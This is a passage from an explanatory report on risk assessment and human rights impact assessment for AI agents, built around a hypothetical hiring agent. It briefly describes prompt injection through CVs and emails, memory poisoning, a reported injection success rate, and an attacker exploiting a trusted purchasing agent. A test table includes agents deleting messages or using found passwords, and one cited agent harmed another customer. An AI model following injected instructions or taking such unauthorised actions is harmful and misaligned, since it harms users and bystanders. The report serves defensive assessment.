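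La Malfa and colleagues tested the scenarios and the taxonomy separately. To test the scenarios, they recruited 45 workers from ten occupations and had each rate ten scenarios from their own occupation. The workers' average ratings were 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for connection to the task. A second language model rated the whole collection 4.81 for plausibility, but one language model's rating of another's work is weak evidence that the scenarios are plausible.

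To test the taxonomy, 26 workers each classified five risks with it and with two older ones. They rated the new taxonomy 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use, against 5.46 for the one it extends. In 130 comparisons between those two, the new one won 54, lost 30 and tied 46. The difference is small, and the main statistical test treats the 130 comparisons as independent although only 26 people made them. High ratings for ease of use also don't show that two workers would put the same risk in the same category, or that a company using the taxonomy would prevent more harm. La Malfa and colleagues warn that their percentages describe the generated collection, not how often the risks occur at work. The taxonomy is best used as a checklist of risks that a team might otherwise forget.

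### Estimating likelihood and harm

Suppose the company finds through testing that the hiring agent wrongly rejects 2% of the 9,000 applicants without foreign qualifications each month and 6% of the 1,000 with them, or 180 and 60 people respectively. The company allows $5 for complaint handling for each of these 240 people, so the expected cost is $1,200 a month. It also estimates that a leak from the applicant database has a 0.1% chance of happening each month and would cost $2 million, which gives an expected cost of $2,000 a month. If the company ranks risks by its own expected loss, it will rank the leak above the wrongful rejections.

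The sums are right, but they rely on a guess about the monthly chance of a leak, so the "$2,000" figure looks more precise than it is. If that chance were below 0.06%, the wrongful rejections would rank first. The company can't learn from its own experience whether the true figure is 0.1% or 0.05%, because even at 0.1% it would wait 83 years on average for one leak.

An expected cost also makes a rare disaster look like a regular expense. The company will pay roughly $1,200 for complaints every month and can budget for it. A leak has an expected cost of $2,000 a month, but the company will pay nothing in almost every month and $2 million in the month a leak happens. The $2,000 figure doesn't show that a leak would put a company with $1 million in reserves out of business.

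Failures can also be linked. An applicant could hide instructions in a CV that make the agent both approve the application and send out other people's data. The company can still add up the expected costs of linked failures, but its worst month will be much worse than it would expect from two separate entries in a risk register. The 60 wrongful rejections are probably linked as well. If the agent misreads diplomas from one country, it will reject the same kinds of people every month.

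The calculation's largest omission is the harm to the applicants. It counts a wrongful rejection as $5, which is the cost to the company, but the applicant may have lost a job. An applicant who never finds out about the mistake won't complain, so the least visible errors cost the company nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real case of harm to an outsider in August. An AI assistant succeeded in booking gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period, but it also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. A human rights impact assessment would start from the people affected, such as that customer or the 60 applicants, and could rank the hiring agent's risks quite differently.

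Companies often lack even rough figures, so they rate likelihood and impact on a scale such as 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with this practice. The basic one is that a rating of 4 means "worse than 3", not "twice as bad as 2", so the product has no definite meaning. The method can even rank a larger risk below a smaller one. Under an old American military standard, a fuel leak of one ounce, five times an hour, gets a medium rating, while a leak of ten pounds once a week gets a high one, even though the first adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on IT security, found that two scenarios with the same score could differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

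Defenders of rough scales reply that even an imperfect common scale makes people compare risks they would otherwise discuss in separate meetings. They argue that the security team has to make its case against the personnel team's, and that the reasons go on record. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) supports the point about recording reasons with a dated log, in which assessors write down each scenario and the reasons for its rating. If a leak happens later, the company can check the log to see whether its assessors overlooked the cause or considered it and misjudged it. Krisper acknowledges that people value risk matrices because they are simple and can be used when data are scarce, but thinks assessors should estimate ranges and simulate the possible losses instead.

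The defenders are right about comparison and records, but neither requires multiplication. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) sets out a coherent way to issue warnings from a matrix and concludes that multiplying certainty by severity is inconsistent with it. A better register for the hiring agent would give the chance of a leak as a range, perhaps 0.01% to 0.5% a month, and list the usual loss, the worst plausible loss and the harm to applicants in separate columns. Managers would still have to decide which risk comes first, but they would have to use judgment instead of relying on a calculated score.

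### How the TrustX framework assigns a tier

Users of the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, from the Responsible AI Institute, describe what an agent can do and reach, and a set of rules assigns the agent to one of three tiers based on their answers. The framework mostly avoids estimates of likelihood.

The user first records the agent's name, identification number, industry and region, and picks one of seven types, such as coding assistant or transaction agent. The user then checks the system against six properties to establish whether it counts as an agent, though the result doesn't affect the tier. Next, the user selects one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. Finally, the user scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. The last column of the table below applies these dimensions to the invented hiring agent.

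| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | The agent acts, and a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | A whole function | The whole enterprise | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 2 |
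| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Outside systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user | A team or department | Enterprise-wide or public | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
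| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Limited | Across sessions, or by inference | 1 |
| Data egress | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External paths | 2 |

An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or operates at autonomy level 5. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and autonomy levels 3 and 4 raise borderline cases to medium. It is low-risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension and its average is below 1.5. A system of several agents takes the tier of its riskiest member. The hiring agent averages 1.83 but is high-risk because it has two scores of 3.

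In practice, an agent's highest score on any dimension, or level 5 autonomy, decides its risk tier. The average score never separates medium risk from low, contrary to the framework's description. An average can reach the 1.5 cutoff only if some dimension scores at least 2, and a single 2 already makes the agent medium-risk. Letting the highest score decide is defensible because nine safe features don't make up for access to medical records. In one of the framework's examples, a decision-support tool averages only 1.42 but is high-risk because it handles regulated data.

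The rule is also strict. ARC's makers scored a typical profile for each of the seven types of agent, and four came out high-risk, three medium and none low. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is rated medium-risk. The makers anticipate the objection that this is too restrictive and reply that early warnings lead to products that last longer. A more practical worry is that if nearly all of a company's agents are rated high-risk, the company learns little from the ratings about which to review first.

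One of the profiles also shows how much the risk rating depends on the scorer. The makers describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but score them 1 for action authority, which their scale reserves for agents that read or advise. Under the scale's wording, the score should be 3, which would move the agents from medium to high risk.

A more serious gap for an agent like the one in the example is that none of ARC's twelve dimensions covers whether the agent makes more mistakes about some people than about others. The hiring agent would get the same scores if it wrongly rejected 60% of applicants with foreign qualifications instead of 6%. A further checklist, on matters such as personal data and credit decisions, affects which controls ARC recommends but not the tier.

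Other schemes weigh the same facts differently. *Recursive Governance* (2026) multiplies impact (up to 10) by autonomy (up to 5) and blends the result with a score for tool access (up to 20):

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool access

The maximum score is 38. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in tier 1, the most serious tier in this scheme, and a score below 15.2 puts it in tier 3. Tool access can contribute at most 8 points, so a long list of tools can't lift an agent out of tier 3 by itself. If assessors gave the hiring agent 8 for impact, 4 for autonomy and 10 for tools, its score would be 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 10 = 23.2, which is in the middle tier. Under ARC, access to a single outside system makes an agent high-risk. The same agent can therefore be high-risk or medium-risk depending on the scheme, so a policy has to specify its tier scheme as well as its autonomy scale.

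### Do assessors agree with each other?

ARC's developers acknowledge that people may interpret the scales differently. They published illustrative scores but have not published any trial of whether different assessors put the same agent in the same tier, or any evidence on whether agents have fewer incidents after classification. Trials of other schemes give some idea of what to expect.

The most encouraging result on agreement between raters comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments. Eight people from universities and industry each rated the severity of 15 of the 25 threats to the protocol. They answered 21 questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated a severity band from the answers. Two people who rated the same threat arrived at the same band 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance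 agreement, was 0.80, but with so few threats the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98. The raters also had an easier job than a company's assessors, because the researchers had already listed the threats and fixed the design of the system.

Agreement was lower in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores in 60% of 30 cases and came within one level in 97%. They tended to disagree when the evidence for a control was a written description rather than something they could inspect. The study treats differences of one level as minor because they hardly affected its final results, but under ARC's rules, one level on one dimension can change the tier. If an agent deserves a 2 on all twelve dimensions, and an assessor has an independent 5%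 chance of mistakenly giving a 3 on each, the chance of at least one mistaken 3, and so of wrongly classifying the agent as high-risk, is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

More detailed instructions may not help if the assessors want different things from the agent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the answers of mental health chatbots, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. Their disagreement was systematic because they had different views of what an AI system should do for a patient. *LITMUS* (2026), a study of risk descriptions for AI uses, also links low agreement to the subjectivity of anticipating harm. A recruiter and a lawyer might differ in the same way over whether a mistaken rejection is "partially reversible". Two people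 should therefore score an agent separately and write down why they differ before agreeing on a number, because averaging their scores would hide disagreement that managers need to know about.

### Choosing safeguards and judging what remains

An agent's risk tier determines the minimum safeguards it needs. ARC recommends documentation, basic human oversight and activity logs for low-risk agents. Medium-risk agents should also have limits on their behaviour, an off-switch and closer monitoring. For high-risk agents, ARC adds third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly board approval. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar scale, from a light self-assessment for low-risk agents to formal safety analysis and independent attack tests for the riskiest, but notes that nobody has yet validated its framework in practice.

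A tier describes the whole agent, so the company still has to match safeguards to particular risks. The surest way to reduce the risk of a leak is to let the hiring agent open only one application at a time, so that an attacker who takes control of it can't copy the whole database. Monitoring would only help the company discover a leak sooner. Krisper criticises a common engineering method for giving a hazard a much lower score if someone is likely to detect it, even though detection doesn't reduce the hazard itself.

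Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies recommends that a person approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the examples include resetting systems and deleting critical records, and the guidance puts reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The company could apply the same principle by having a recruiter check every rejection of an applicant with foreign qualifications. To maintain recruiters' skills, it could also have them screen a random sample of applications each month without seeing the agent's recommendation.

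Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent rejects 600 applicants with foreign qualifications a month, and that recruiters take five minutes to check each rejection and catch 40 of the 60 mistakes. Two hundred wrongful rejections then remain, and the cost of handling complaints falls from $1,200 to $1,000. The checks take 50 hours, which cost $1,500 at $30 an hour. If the company counted only its own losses, it should drop the safeguard, because it would be spending $1,500 to save $200. The reason to keep the safeguard is that 40 more people a month get a fair hearing, which a calculation of company losses leaves out.

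Somebody then has to accept or refuse the residual risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out this hiring agent as designed. A company that goes ahead should record who accepted the risk, on what evidence, and which result would change their decision. Whoever accepts the risk should not be the manager whose budget benefits from the agent.

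### What should trigger a new assessment

A risk assessment describes an agent as it was when assessed. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* describes how individually reasonable changes can transform a cautious pilot over eighteen months. Staff relax a confirmation step because the agent has been reliable, then connect another system, then raise a spending limit, and nobody considers the combined effect. The institute recommends deciding in advance which changes require a new assessment, before anyone is under pressure to argue that nothing important has changed.

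For the hiring agent, the list might include:

- a new tool, such as access to an outside database of foreign qualifications;
- new data, such as applicants' social media profiles;
- a new model, or a new version of the old one;
- more autonomy, such as permission to decide the unclear cases that it now refers to a recruiter.

The company will not always know when a model has changed. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* warns that a supplier can update a model or withdraw a tool, and that the effects may stay hidden until something goes wrong. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to give notice of such changes. The institute wants changes in capability, rather than fixed dates, to prompt reassessment, but a fixed annual reassessment takes little effort and guards against changes that nobody reported.

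Companies need to keep checking an agent's permissions after deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company that gave a purchasing agent broad permissions and reviewed them only once, when it first deployed the agent. Other agents came to rely on the purchasing agent, and an attacker who took over one minor tool could then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs looked normal because a trusted agent had carried out every action.

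When a company reassesses an agent, it should compare the individual scores and not just the tier. If the hiring agent gains access to the outside database, its score for system reach rises from 2 to 3. The agent was already high-risk, so its tier stays the same, and a manager who looks only at the tier would miss the change.

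## How a human rights impact assessment of an agent is done

A team doing a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) of the hypothetical hiring agent starts with its effects on applicants, whereas the risk register lists the agent's 240 wrongful rejections a month as a small cost to the company.

BSR's 2025 guide for practitioners divides a human rights impact assessment into seven steps: define the scope, secure support inside the company, gather evidence, talk to people inside and outside the company, identify effects on human rights, rank those effects, and decide what to do. BSR doesn't think there is one right way to do an assessment, but it expects assessors always to consider all recognised human rights, rank harms by how badly they affect people, and pay special attention to vulnerable groups.

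### Scope, support and evidence

The scope can be a model, a product, a single use, a customer or a country. A narrow scope gives more specific findings. For example, assessing one recruitment agent for one company's vacancies can show that it misreads diplomas from a particular country, whereas assessing "AI in recruitment" will only lead to the well-known conclusion that AI may discriminate. The scope should also include the process around the agent, because much of the harm comes from sending rejections that nobody has checked.

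Next, the assessors explain the purpose of the work to everyone who will take part in it or have to act on it. For the hiring agent, this includes the engineers, the lawyers, the recruiters and whoever pays for the recruiters' time. A product team that first hears of the assessment when the report arrives will probably defend its product. The assessors also settle at this stage who can delay the launch.

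Evidence for the assessment includes technical documents, test results, academic research, press coverage and reports from civil society groups. Some of it has to come from the supplier. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) lists what companies that use AI should ask about a high-risk system: which significant risks the supplier found, how it ranked them, what it did about them, how it tracks the results, and whether it has helped to remedy any harm. If the supplier won't answer, the company can use academic studies and independent reports while it keeps asking.

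### Talking to the people affected

The OECD considers consultation meaningful if it is two-way, in good faith and responsive to people's views. Those affected should get truthful and complete information and a chance to comment before the company makes major decisions.

Consulting the people affected by the hiring agent is hard, because the applicants it wrongly rejected have the most to tell and most of them don't know that a mistake occurred. BSR suggests using a company's existing research with users, but the agent's users are recruiters. The company could instead ask an outside interviewer to contact a sample of past applicants, because people who hope to apply again may not want to criticise the company directly. Trade unions and organisations that support migrants could add what they have heard from many job seekers.

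BSR decides whom to include by looking for four sources of vulnerability. Laws may favor one group over another, as when a work permit ties someone to one employer. Social customs may marginalize a group. Poverty or disability may make ordinary procedures harder to use. Some people need to stay hidden and so don't speak up, such as job applicants whose current employer doesn't know they are looking for work and who would be exposed by a database leak.

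Consultation is also the main difference between an HRIA and a lighter human rights assessment. BSR's seven steps call for outside consultation only "if feasible and appropriate", so a team could complete all seven after interviewing some engineers and a professor, but the result would be a human rights assessment rather than an HRIA. The lighter version is a sensible way to find out whether an agent needs closer study, but a poor basis for launching an agent that rejects people. Since companies use the two names loosely, the list of people interviewed is a better guide to what a company did than the title of its report.

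### Going through the rights

The assessors then take a list of all internationally recognised human rights and go through it one right at a time, asking how the agent could affect each. The list comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main United Nations covenants and the core conventions of the International Labour Organization. For the hiring agent, the results might include these:

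| Right | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Equality and non-discrimination | The agent wrongly rejects applicants with foreign qualifications three times as often as others |
| Work | Qualified people lose a chance of a job |
| Privacy | An attacker obtains applicants' addresses and employment histories |
| Freedom of association | The agent marks down applicants who mention a post in a trade union |
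| Disability rights | The agent treats a gap caused by illness as a lack of commitment |
| Recruiters' labour rights | Recruiters lose skills, and later perhaps their jobs |

The company has measured the first effect, but the trade union and disability rows are guesses it still has to test. Most security checklists would not prompt those guesses. BSR argues that assessors who start from a ready-made list of AI risks, or from nothing, are more likely to miss harms outside their own experience. This is plausible, but BSR does not compare what different teams found. A long list of rights can tempt assessors to write something in every row. BSR tells them to keep only the rights that matter for the product, so the hiring team can remove freedom from torture.

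Harms can also add up. If 50 employers buy the same agent and it misreads a person's diploma in the same way each time, that person could be shut out of much of a profession, which is far worse than one rejection. BSR calls such effects cumulative and notes that several organisations can produce them together. An employer that does its own assessment will easily miss this, and the supplier is better placed to see it.

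### Why severity comes before cost

The team now ranks the harms. The three parts of severity are gravity (called scale), the number of people affected (scope) and the possibility of repair (remediability). BSR combines severity with likelihood and calls the result salience. Its sample scale has five levels for each criterion. Applied to the hiring agent's two largest risks, with 5 as the worst level, it might give these ratings:

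| Criterion | Wrongful rejection | Leak of the applicant database |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1: 2.4% of applicants | 5: everyone in the database |
| Scale | 3: direct and serious | 3: direct and serious |
| Remediability | 4: rarely possible once someone else has the job | 4: rarely possible once the data are out |
| Likelihood | 5: already happening | 1: about 1% a year |

The ratings in each column add up to 13 and multiply to 60, so the two risks can't be ranked by score. BSR warns against letting numbers override professional judgement.

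Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that can't address every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to repair. Wrongful rejections rank first because they are already happening, and each month of delay adds 240 people who may lose their chance when someone else gets the job. The leak still needs attention, and the OECD expects companies to monitor both severe but unlikely risks and milder but common ones.

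The table also shows a weakness in the sample scale, which measures scope as a share of the relevant population. Wrongful rejection gets the lowest scope rating, although it affects 2,880 people a year. A company that had ten times as many applicants and wrongly rejected ten times as many would get the same rating. BSR adjusts the ranges for each client and would need to do so in this case.

The assessment ranks harms by severity before cost to the company, because that cost depends heavily on whether the people harmed can challenge the company. A mistake that harms an executive with a lawyer may cost far more than one that harms an applicant who never learns of it. Ranking harms by the company's losses would give the least protection to people who can't complain. Cost still matters when the company chooses a remedy, and the OECD expects effort in proportion to the company's size, its involvement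 and the severity of the harm.

Human recruiters also make mistakes, so the assessment should compare the agent with them. Suppose that before the company had the agent, its recruiters wrongly rejected 3% of all applicants, or 270 without foreign qualifications and 30 with them. The agent has then reduced the total from 300 to 240 but increased wrongful rejections of people with foreign qualifications from 30 to 60. The overall gain is a reason to repair the agent instead of scrapping it. It doesn't excuse the harm to people with foreign qualifications, since the Guiding Principles do not let a company offset a failure to respect rights with good it does elsewhere.

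### The company's part in the harm

What a company should do about a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or is only directly linked to it. The employer causes the wrongful rejections, because the agent acts on its behalf and no other organisation decides who gets an interview.

The supplier's part is harder to judge. The OECD says a company contributes to a harm if its activities combine with someone else's to cause it, or if they lead, help or encourage another company to cause it. The contribution must be substantial. In one OECD scenario, a company sells a system that monitors employees' messages and flags employees who often criticise their employer. A customer reportedly fined for union busting uses it to choose whom to dismiss. The seller contributes to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to cause harm, the system lacked safeguards, and the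 customer's record was a warning.

In a second version, a university obtains the same system for a productivity study, then secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. The OECD concludes that the seller did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated use seemed harmless and nobody could have foreseen that the university was a risky customer. That conclusion seems lenient, since the product still lacked safeguards against an obvious misuse.

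By the same reasoning, a supplier probably contributes to wrongful rejections if it sells an agent for screening applications, knows that the agent misreads foreign diplomas and doesn't tell its customers. A model developer that warned against unchecked use in hiring is at most directly linked to those rejections. These positions can change. If the employer reports the fault and the supplier does nothing for a year, the supplier will find it harder to argue that it did not contribute.

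The employer may also be linked to harm further up the supply chain. In an OECD example, a company trains an AI system on medical images bought from a firm whose workers suffer mentally from labelling graphic pictures. The buyer is directly linked to that harm, and may contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing. It should use its influence, or leverage, over the firm. A small employer has little leverage over a large model developer, so the OECD encourages smaller companies to work together, within the limits of competition law.

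### Action and follow-up

The company could have recruiters check only the rejections of people with foreign qualifications, which caught 40 of 60 mistakes in the earlier example. It could instead have them check every rejection. Suppose this would catch three quarters of the mistakes in both groups.

| Human check | Wrongly rejected without foreign qualifications | Wrongly rejected with foreign qualifications | Total |
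|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 (2%) | 60 (6%) | 240 |
| Foreign qualifications only | 180 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 200 |
| Every rejection | 45 (0.5%) | 15 (1.5%) | 60 |

The narrower check makes the two rates equal but leaves 200 people wrongly rejected. The full check leaves only 60, though applicants with foreign qualifications are still three times as likely to be among them. Because the full check is better for both groups, equal rates alone would be a bad target, but the remaining disparity needs its own remedy. To bring the rate for applicants with foreign qualifications down to 0.5%, recruiters would have to catch 55 of the 60 mistakes in that group, which is difficult for people who read rejections all day. It would be more reliable to stop the agent from rejecting anyone whose diploma it can't interpret.

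The company also owes a remedy to the people it has already wrongly rejected. According to the OECD, a remedy should restore people as far as possible to the position they would have been in without the harm. The company can reinstate the application if the vacancy is still open, or otherwise offer an interview for the next similar post, an apology or compensation. Because it has the old applications on file, it can look for mistakes without waiting for complaints.

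Future applicants need a way to challenge a rejection. The OECD recommends explaining the main factors behind a decision in terms an ordinary person can follow. A rejection email could state that an AI system screened the application and name a person who will review the decision. It could also give the main reason, such as "Your foreign diploma did not match the requirements", so that the applicant can spot the mistake.

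### Where the assessment fits into due diligence

An HRIA covers only part of a company's responsibility. The OECD sets out six due diligence steps, which companies should repeat and may carry out at the same time.

| Due diligence step | Corresponding part of the HRIA | For the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management | Internal support | A senior manager answers for the agent |
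| 2. Identify and assess harm | Scope, evidence, consultation, rights and ranking | The team finds the 240 wrongful rejections |
| 3. Stop, prevent and reduce harm | Choice of action | Recruiters check rejections |
| 4. Track the results | None | The company counts mistakes in each group every month |
| 5. Communicate | None | The company publishes what it found and did |
| 6. Provide or support remedy | None | The company contacts people it wrongly rejected |

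A company could complete an excellent HRIA and still leave half the steps in the table undone. The OECD thinks its approach fills gaps in other AI frameworks, particularly on consultation and remedy. Its own comparison supports this, because it lists matching provisions in the EU AI Act for most steps but none for remedy.

The guidance is voluntary, although people can bring complaints to the National Contact Points that governments run to promote the OECD's wider standards for business. Australia's contact point calls it the most comprehensive guidance on AI risk management available (AusNCP, *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026). OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, objects that the guidance lacks a proper list of the harms AI can do to people, workers and the environment, and fails to confront repressive governments' use of AI.

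The OECD left out a fixed list so that the text would not become outdated. It gives examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs, and names law enforcement and intelligence agencies among the users who affect a system's risk. But OECD Watch's complaint is fair for a company with no human rights staff, which may not recognise a harm that nobody has described to it. Such a company can use BSR's list of rights alongside the six steps. OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful, especially its emphasis on consulting affected people at every step.

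### What the United Nations reports add

The 2025 report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights covers companies and governments that buy AI systems without developing them. It draws on more than 75 written submissions and concludes that many businesses are only beginning to understand how the AI they use affects human rights. The report concentrates on systems built for specific tasks, so it applies better to the hiring agent's job than to the general-purpose model inside the agent.

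According to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a record of the report's presentation, the Working Group wants businesses to disclose their use of AI and its risks, and to set up ways for people to complain. It also wants to shift the burden of proof to AI providers. This would help a rejected applicant, who can't see how the agent read a diploma and so has little chance of proving it made a mistake.

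CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises a report that the UN human rights office published in June 2026 on what governments should do. The office recommends that governments require HRIAs, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in real use, and that people be able to contest decisions made with AI and get a human review. It also wants due diligence to cover collective and cumulative harms, such as the harm caused when many employers use the same faulty agent. The report places no new duty on private employers because it addresses governments, but if governments follow it, much of what is now voluntary will become law.

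Neither report is a manual for a product team. The UN's B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology, has been preparing one, the Product-Level Human Rights Due Diligence Guide. The guide was still unfinished in July 2026, according to *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), Research ICT Africa's account of a B-Tech panel in Geneva.

### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27, as adopted in 2024, applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services when they use most kinds of high-risk AI. It also applies to any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

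Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer must send the results to the national supervisory authority and update the assessment if it considers that any of these details have changed. It may reuse an earlier assessment or one by the provider, or build on a data protection impact assessment that partly overlaps with it.

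These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The part of the Act that contains Article 27 will now apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those uses include employment screening, and the original date was 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

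A private employer's hiring agent will therefore count as high-risk, and the employer will have duties such as assigning competent people to oversee it. But the employer will generally not need a FRIA, because hiring is not one of the private uses that Article 27 covers. A bank, for example, will have to assess its credit-scoring system but not its hiring agent, while a city council that buys the same hiring agent will have to assess it. Applicants face the same risk with either employer, so the distinction is hard to defend from their point of view.

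Even where the law requires a FRIA, it can be less thorough than an HRIA. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to rank harms by severity, publish the result or consult affected people, such as applicants.

### Assessing an agent that keeps changing

An HRIA, like any risk assessment, goes out of date when the agent changes or when applicants learn which phrases improve their chances. Suppose 1,000 people with foreign qualifications apply each month, and an update raises the share wrongly rejected from 6% to 10%. That means 40 more wrongful rejections a month, or 320 by the next annual assessment if it is eight months away.

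The usual reply is that due diligence is meant to be ongoing, as the Guiding Principles describe it. In 2026 the UN human rights office repeated that assessments of AI cannot be one-off exercises, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. The OECD recommends reviewing the initial search for risks regularly and after significant changes.

This answers the objection in principle, but in practice a company can't interview applicants every day, the way it can count mistakes. The OECD acknowledges that the speed of change in AI may force companies to adapt how they consult people, but it doesn't say how often they need to consult them.

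One solution is to separate the findings that go out of date quickly from those that last. Error rates, permissions and the agent's tools can change overnight, so the company should monitor them continuously. Who applies for the jobs, which rights are at stake and how much a lost job hurts change much more slowly, so the company can review them every year, or sooner if the monitoring shows a problem or the agent gets a new task. In the example, the team would see the jump to 10% in a monthly count within weeks and could investigate that one harm without repeating the whole HRIA.

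Monthly monitoring works only if the first assessment identified the right things to count. If nobody thought of trade union members, the monthly figures won't show that the agent is giving them lower scores. The company still needs complaints and new interviews to find harms it isn't measuring.

### Separate assessments or built-in questions

A company can do an HRIA as a separate project or add human rights questions to its existing product reviews. A separate project gives the team time for research and consultation and makes it easier to involve people who have no stake in the launch, but it is slow and expensive. Salesforce reviewed about 610 AI features and internal uses in one year, and no company could conduct that many full HRIAs.

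Built-in questions reach many more products, and engineers get them while they can still change the design. In *Human Layer of AI*, Runyon (2026) argues that policy and engineering teams should share responsibility for safeguards, so that principles such as fairness become specific requirements. At the B-Tech panel, Pria Chetty of Research ICT Africa similarly proposed writing human rights conditions into the technical specifications that product teams already produce. For the hiring agent, a specification might set a maximum rate of wrongful rejection for each group, which engineers would have to meet like any other requirement.

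An impact assessment can become a form-filling exercise. The panellists in Geneva described due diligence that becomes a compliance exercise, completed before a product reaches the countries where people will use it. The product team also has an interest in answering "no" wherever a "yes" would delay its launch. UN Global Compact's *HRDD Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) credits an unnamed software company's built-in process with safer launches and fewer cases of misuse, but an anonymous example is weak evidence that the method works.

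BSR recommends combining a broad, separate assessment with screening of individual products. The company first identifies which products, customers and countries carry the greatest risks to people. It then turns those findings into a short set of screening questions, and any product flagged in screening gets a full assessment. BSR would reserve full assessments for new areas of technology, significant new products, major business decisions and high-risk uses. It also suggests a committee with the power to stop a product or demand changes, which would give the findings more force than a report alone.

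The HRIA is hard to time under either approach. Early in development, the product is easy to change, but the team may not know what it will do. Just before launch, the team knows much more about the product but has much less room to change it. For the hiring agent, the company could identify the rights at stake before it chooses a supplier and finish the HRIA after a trial in which recruiters still make every decision.

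This combination is the most practical arrangement, provided that someone checks the screening. A few questions are enough for an agent that books meeting rooms, but one that rejects job applicants needs a full HRIA. The serious mistake is to classify an agent like the second as low-risk. To catch such mistakes, a company could have someone outside the product team reassess a few randomly chosen "low-risk" agents each year.

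## Testing agents before release

Tests of an agent have to cover what it does as well as what it writes, so El Filali and Bedar want testers to judge its behaviour over a whole run. If the hiring agent writes a fair summary of one application and then sets a different applicant's status to "rejected", a tester who reads only the summary will pass the agent.

### The same model in different products

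Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. Few agent products have their own card, and a model's results don't carry over reliably to every product that contains it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported an example from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the model worked through a graphical interface by clicking on a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so a company that relied only on the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk of an agent that uses a screen.

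Memory can create a similar gap in testing. A stranger's email on Monday might leave a false note in the complaints agent's memory, which the agent then relies on when answering someone else on Friday. Testers who wipe the memory between runs will miss this.

The agent also needs the same permissions during testing that it will have after release, but on a copy of the live systems. If testers give the hiring agent a new account and the IT department later installs it with an old administrator account, the tests will not have covered what the agent can do with administrator permissions.

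### Five kinds of test

For the complaints agent, the main tests might look like this:

| Test | Set-up | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The agent handles 200 old complaints in a copy of the mailbox | It refunds the wrong order or leaves a complaint open |
| Obedience to company policy | A simulated customer presses for a refund after the deadline | It grants the refund |
| Resistance to prompt injection | An incoming email contains an instruction aimed at the agent | It follows the instruction |
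| Refusal of harmful tasks | An employee asks for a colleague's private details | It collects them |
| Destructive or unauthorised actions | The agent could finish sooner by deleting messages or using a password it comes across | It does so |

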